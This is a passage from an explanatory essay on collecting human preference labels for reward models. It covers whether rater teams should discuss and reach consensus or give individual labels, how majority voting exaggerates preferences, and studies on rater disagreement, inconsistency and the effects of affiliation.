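A developer may instead want to learn a community's views, such as whether people find a response offensive. The developer then needs to know how much people disagree, which a team's single answer hides. Discussion can also make raters less typical of users. Three people who have spent ten minutes examining a joke may no longer react like users who read it once.

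Coyne likens raters with authority to a "mini-legislature" that settles questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Their authority comes from being a representative sample of the public, not from knowing the right answer. Legislatures debate before they vote, so discussion suits this role and gives a minority a chance to make its case. But two or three people can't represent a population, and requiring them to agree rewards whoever is most stubborn. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point, partly because people who lose one vote may win others. A group that loses every vote has less reason to accept the result.

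Developers sometimes mix these roles. In early work on preference data, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves but also kept a chat channel for hard cases. Coyne argues that this diluted the raters' judgements with the company's own, though it may have been necessary in practice. A channel without company staff would remove that influence, but the most talkative raters could still set the standard for everyone else.

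Coyne recommends different procedures for judging different qualities, so a developer could pay raters to discuss factual accuracy and collect individual labels on offensiveness. Agreement between raters would be a sensible check on the accuracy labels but not on the offensiveness labels.

### How much disagreement is a matter of taste?

Ordinary preference labels combine these qualities in a single choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined what raters disagree about when they make that choice. They used two datasets with several labels per comparison, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and set aside cases where raters had only slight preferences. Raters preferred different responses in 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and judged the causes, often finding more than one:

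| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual mistakes and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Raters could often resolve a dispute about an error by checking it, but errors played a part in at most a quarter of these disagreements. When a request is unclear, two raters might discover through discussion that they read it differently, but they still wouldn't know what the user meant. When they disagree about length, reaching consensus mostly determines whose taste the label records. The percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes themselves and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa was just under 0.6).

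Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on these data. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority votes gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning where raters had agreed, and 66% where most raters had called the comparison a tie. Training on every individual label reduced these figures to 67% and 58%, but both models still treated comparisons that divided raters much like those on which they agreed. The researchers did better with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, which raised the area under the curve for telling divided comparisons from agreed ones by 0.16. Such a model has to learn from raters' separate labels, which a team's single answer would replace.

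Discarding disagreement may also weaken the language model that developers train in the end. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related requests. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, scored the results:

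| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The last row is weak evidence about consensus. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so this version probably contained far less training data. Its raters had also agreed by chance or conviction, not through discussion. The comparison between averages and majority votes is more informative, because both leave at most one rating per response. Averages, which preserve some of a dissenter's influence, worked better, but the majority-vote version may have lost the responses that had no majority.

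### Consensus exaggerates preferences

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. If each rater labels alone, A wins 70% of the labels, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Now suppose the raters form many teams of three, and each team reports only what most of its members prefer. A wins if all three prefer it or if exactly two do:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

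The reward model then sees A winning 78.4% of the time and fits a gap of 1.29. Nobody's opinion has changed, but the gap is half as large again. The effect grows with larger teams:

| People who prefer A | Gap, individual labels | Gap, teams of three | Gap, teams of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

This is the benefit the Condorcet jury theorem predicts if A is factually correct and B is wrong. But if A is merely shorter, the reward model overestimates how many people prefer shorter responses, and reinforcement learning then favours them more than users do.

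Real teams don't always follow their initial majority. If the lone dissenter persuades the other two in a fraction $q$ of the divided teams, A's share in this example becomes

$$0.784 - 0.252q$$

At $q = 1/3$ this is exactly 70%, and the distortion disappears because each member's preference is equally likely to become the team's label. Consensus exaggerates the majority's preference if dissenters win less often than this, and understates it if they win more often. In factual disputes, a developer would want dissenters to win whenever they are right. In matters of taste, there is no such reason for them to win, so the team's label depends on who is persuasive.

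Developers can produce the same distortion without any discussion among raters. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, used 12 raters in three groups of four to compare 200 pairs of outputs, with each rater working alone. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and then another across the three groups, partly to reduce the influence of outliers. This procedure can almost erase a minority's preference from the results. If 70% of people preferred one output in a pair and 30% preferred the other, it would choose the first 72% of the time, declare a tie 26% of the time and choose the second only 2% of the time.

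### Three labels that count for less than three

A developer could avoid the exaggeration by letting three raters talk and then collecting a private label from each. These labels still contain less information than three independent ones, because a mistake can spread in the discussion, and reward model training would then count it three times.

A formula from Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, shows how much this matters. They studied estimates of how a group would judge an item, not discussion, but the same statistics apply. If each of $k$ estimates has average error $\mu$ and variance $V$, and the correlation between any two raters' remaining errors is $\gamma$, the expected squared error of their average is

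$$\mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

More raters reduce only the last term. Setting the two variance terms equal to $V/n$, the variance of an average of $n$ independent estimates, gives

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\gamma}$$

With three raters and a correlation of 0.5, $n$ is 1.5, meaning the three labels are worth 1.5 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 1.15. A developer who knew the correlation could reduce the weight of each label accordingly. But the formula doesn't account for the possibility that discussion may reduce $\mu$, the error that all the raters share. That could matter more than the lost independence for a factual question, but for a question of taste there may be no shared error to correct.

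Language models are also an alternative to small teams when the aim is to measure a community's views. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. One model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five ratings by members of the group. If three labels given after discussion provide only as much information as one and a half independent labels, they would probably be less accurate than that model's estimate. The researchers caution that human raters are still important for small or very specific groups and where participation itself matters, as it does for raters with authority.

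### Labels without a settled preference

The argument for keeping individual labels depends on those labels recording real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many do not. They looked for people who had rated the same or very similar items more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same chatbot reply to "Hello". Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in wording.

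Most raters were more consistent than that. When two requests meant the same thing, 71% of the paired scores differed by no more than 15 points, and 17% differed by more than 30. But more consistent raters also judged requests to be more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

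The new verdicts weren't necessarily better. Someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may have favoured strict raters as well as careful ones. Removing raters at random would flip some close votes too. And these raters scored single items, so their inconsistency may not carry over to choices between two responses.

Discussion could help with some of these unstable answers. A partner would probably notice that the two reactor requests are equivalent. Another rater gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Talking it over could help the rater consider both possibilities at once, and the label would then reflect a considered judgement. But if neither partner has any real opinion of a greeting,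 their agreement only makes an arbitrary answer look reliable.

Raters may also adopt a partner's answer in place of their own. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when researchers had swapped their preferences. People who mistake the opposite choice for their own might accept a partner's just as easily. One remedy the paper recommends is deliberation in which raters state their criteria before committing to an answer. A rater who has already written that accuracy matters more than layout would at least notice when a partner's argument conflicts with that.

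In *Better Together?* (2024), groups of non-experts discussed whether a public body should use an AI system. In one group, three people switched from "no" to "yes". The researchers suspected groupthink because a remark that AI is inevitable, made without evidence, prompted a quick decision despite remaining disagreement. This was only one group, but its final vote alone would have looked like a considered consensus.

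Even when people give reasons, their judgements don't necessarily improve. Goyal and colleagues also analysed discussions of politics and climate policy among 617 people in 116 groups. Opinions tended to move in the direction that speakers had supported, and the link was stronger when speakers gave more examples or anecdotes. A vivid anecdote about one bad chatbot response could similarly sway a team, even if the problem is rare. However, this is only an association, and the briefings may partly explain both what speakers said and how opinions changed.

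*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback reflects the interface used to collect it as well as people's underlying preferences. A chat window with a partner and a party label beside the partner's name would both be part of that interface.

### Recording affiliation and showing it

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers can't use affiliation to identify careless raters. But affiliation can help explain why raters' judgements differ, which gives developers a reason to record it.

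In Ali and colleagues' study, men rated the same kinds of response as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These figures come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's (*p* = 0.002), and those trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' (*p* = 0.010).

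These effects are small compared with the 0.242 fall in toxicity from training on all the ratings. GPT-4o-mini's scores show that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour, which a developer would miss without a record of who the raters were. They don't show that the liberals' ratings were better, because GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to the liberals' than to the conservatives'.

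With such a record, a developer can compare a model's behaviour with each group's preferences or decide how much weight to give each group. Coyne cites jury learning, a method that predicts individual raters' answers and lets the developer choose which groups make up the "jury". Raters don't need to know anything about each other for any of this.

If teams submit only joint labels, the record is much less useful because it can hide differences between groups. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another prefer response A. Separate labels would show both figures. If the developer instead pairs one person from each group, and pairs who disagree are equally likely to settle on either response, A wins 60% of the joint labels. A would also win 60% if 60% of each group preferred it, or if everyone in one group and only 20% of the other did. Even knowing who was in each pair, the developer couldn't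 tell whose view the reward model had learned. Collecting each person's label before the discussion would preserve that information.

Showing teammates each other's affiliation could change the preference labels they give. Nobody appears to have tested this, but in the experiment with fact-checking notes, showing party affiliation removed most of the gain from joint writing. A rater whose partner sees them as "Republican 2" might choose the response that Republicans are expected to prefer. The display would then account for part of the recorded gap between the parties, and a model trained to respect that gap would learn the distortion. Raters could also defer too easily to a partner from their own party, which would make the gap look larger.

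A group label is a poor guide to what any one partner thinks. Ali and colleagues found low agreement on toxicity within each group they compared (alpha between 0.33 and 0.44). Raters who treated a partner as a typical woman or conservative would often be wrong about that person's view of a particular response.

The case for showing affiliation is stronger when a shared background is the reason for the discussion. Bergman and colleagues formed separate groups of women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants so that people could discuss harms their communities face. About a fifth of the rule categories that came out of these discussions concerned impartiality, which was absent from the published rules for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. The study had no mixed groups and no groups with hidden identities, so we can't tell whether the shared identity made people more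 forthcoming or the same concerns would have emerged without it.
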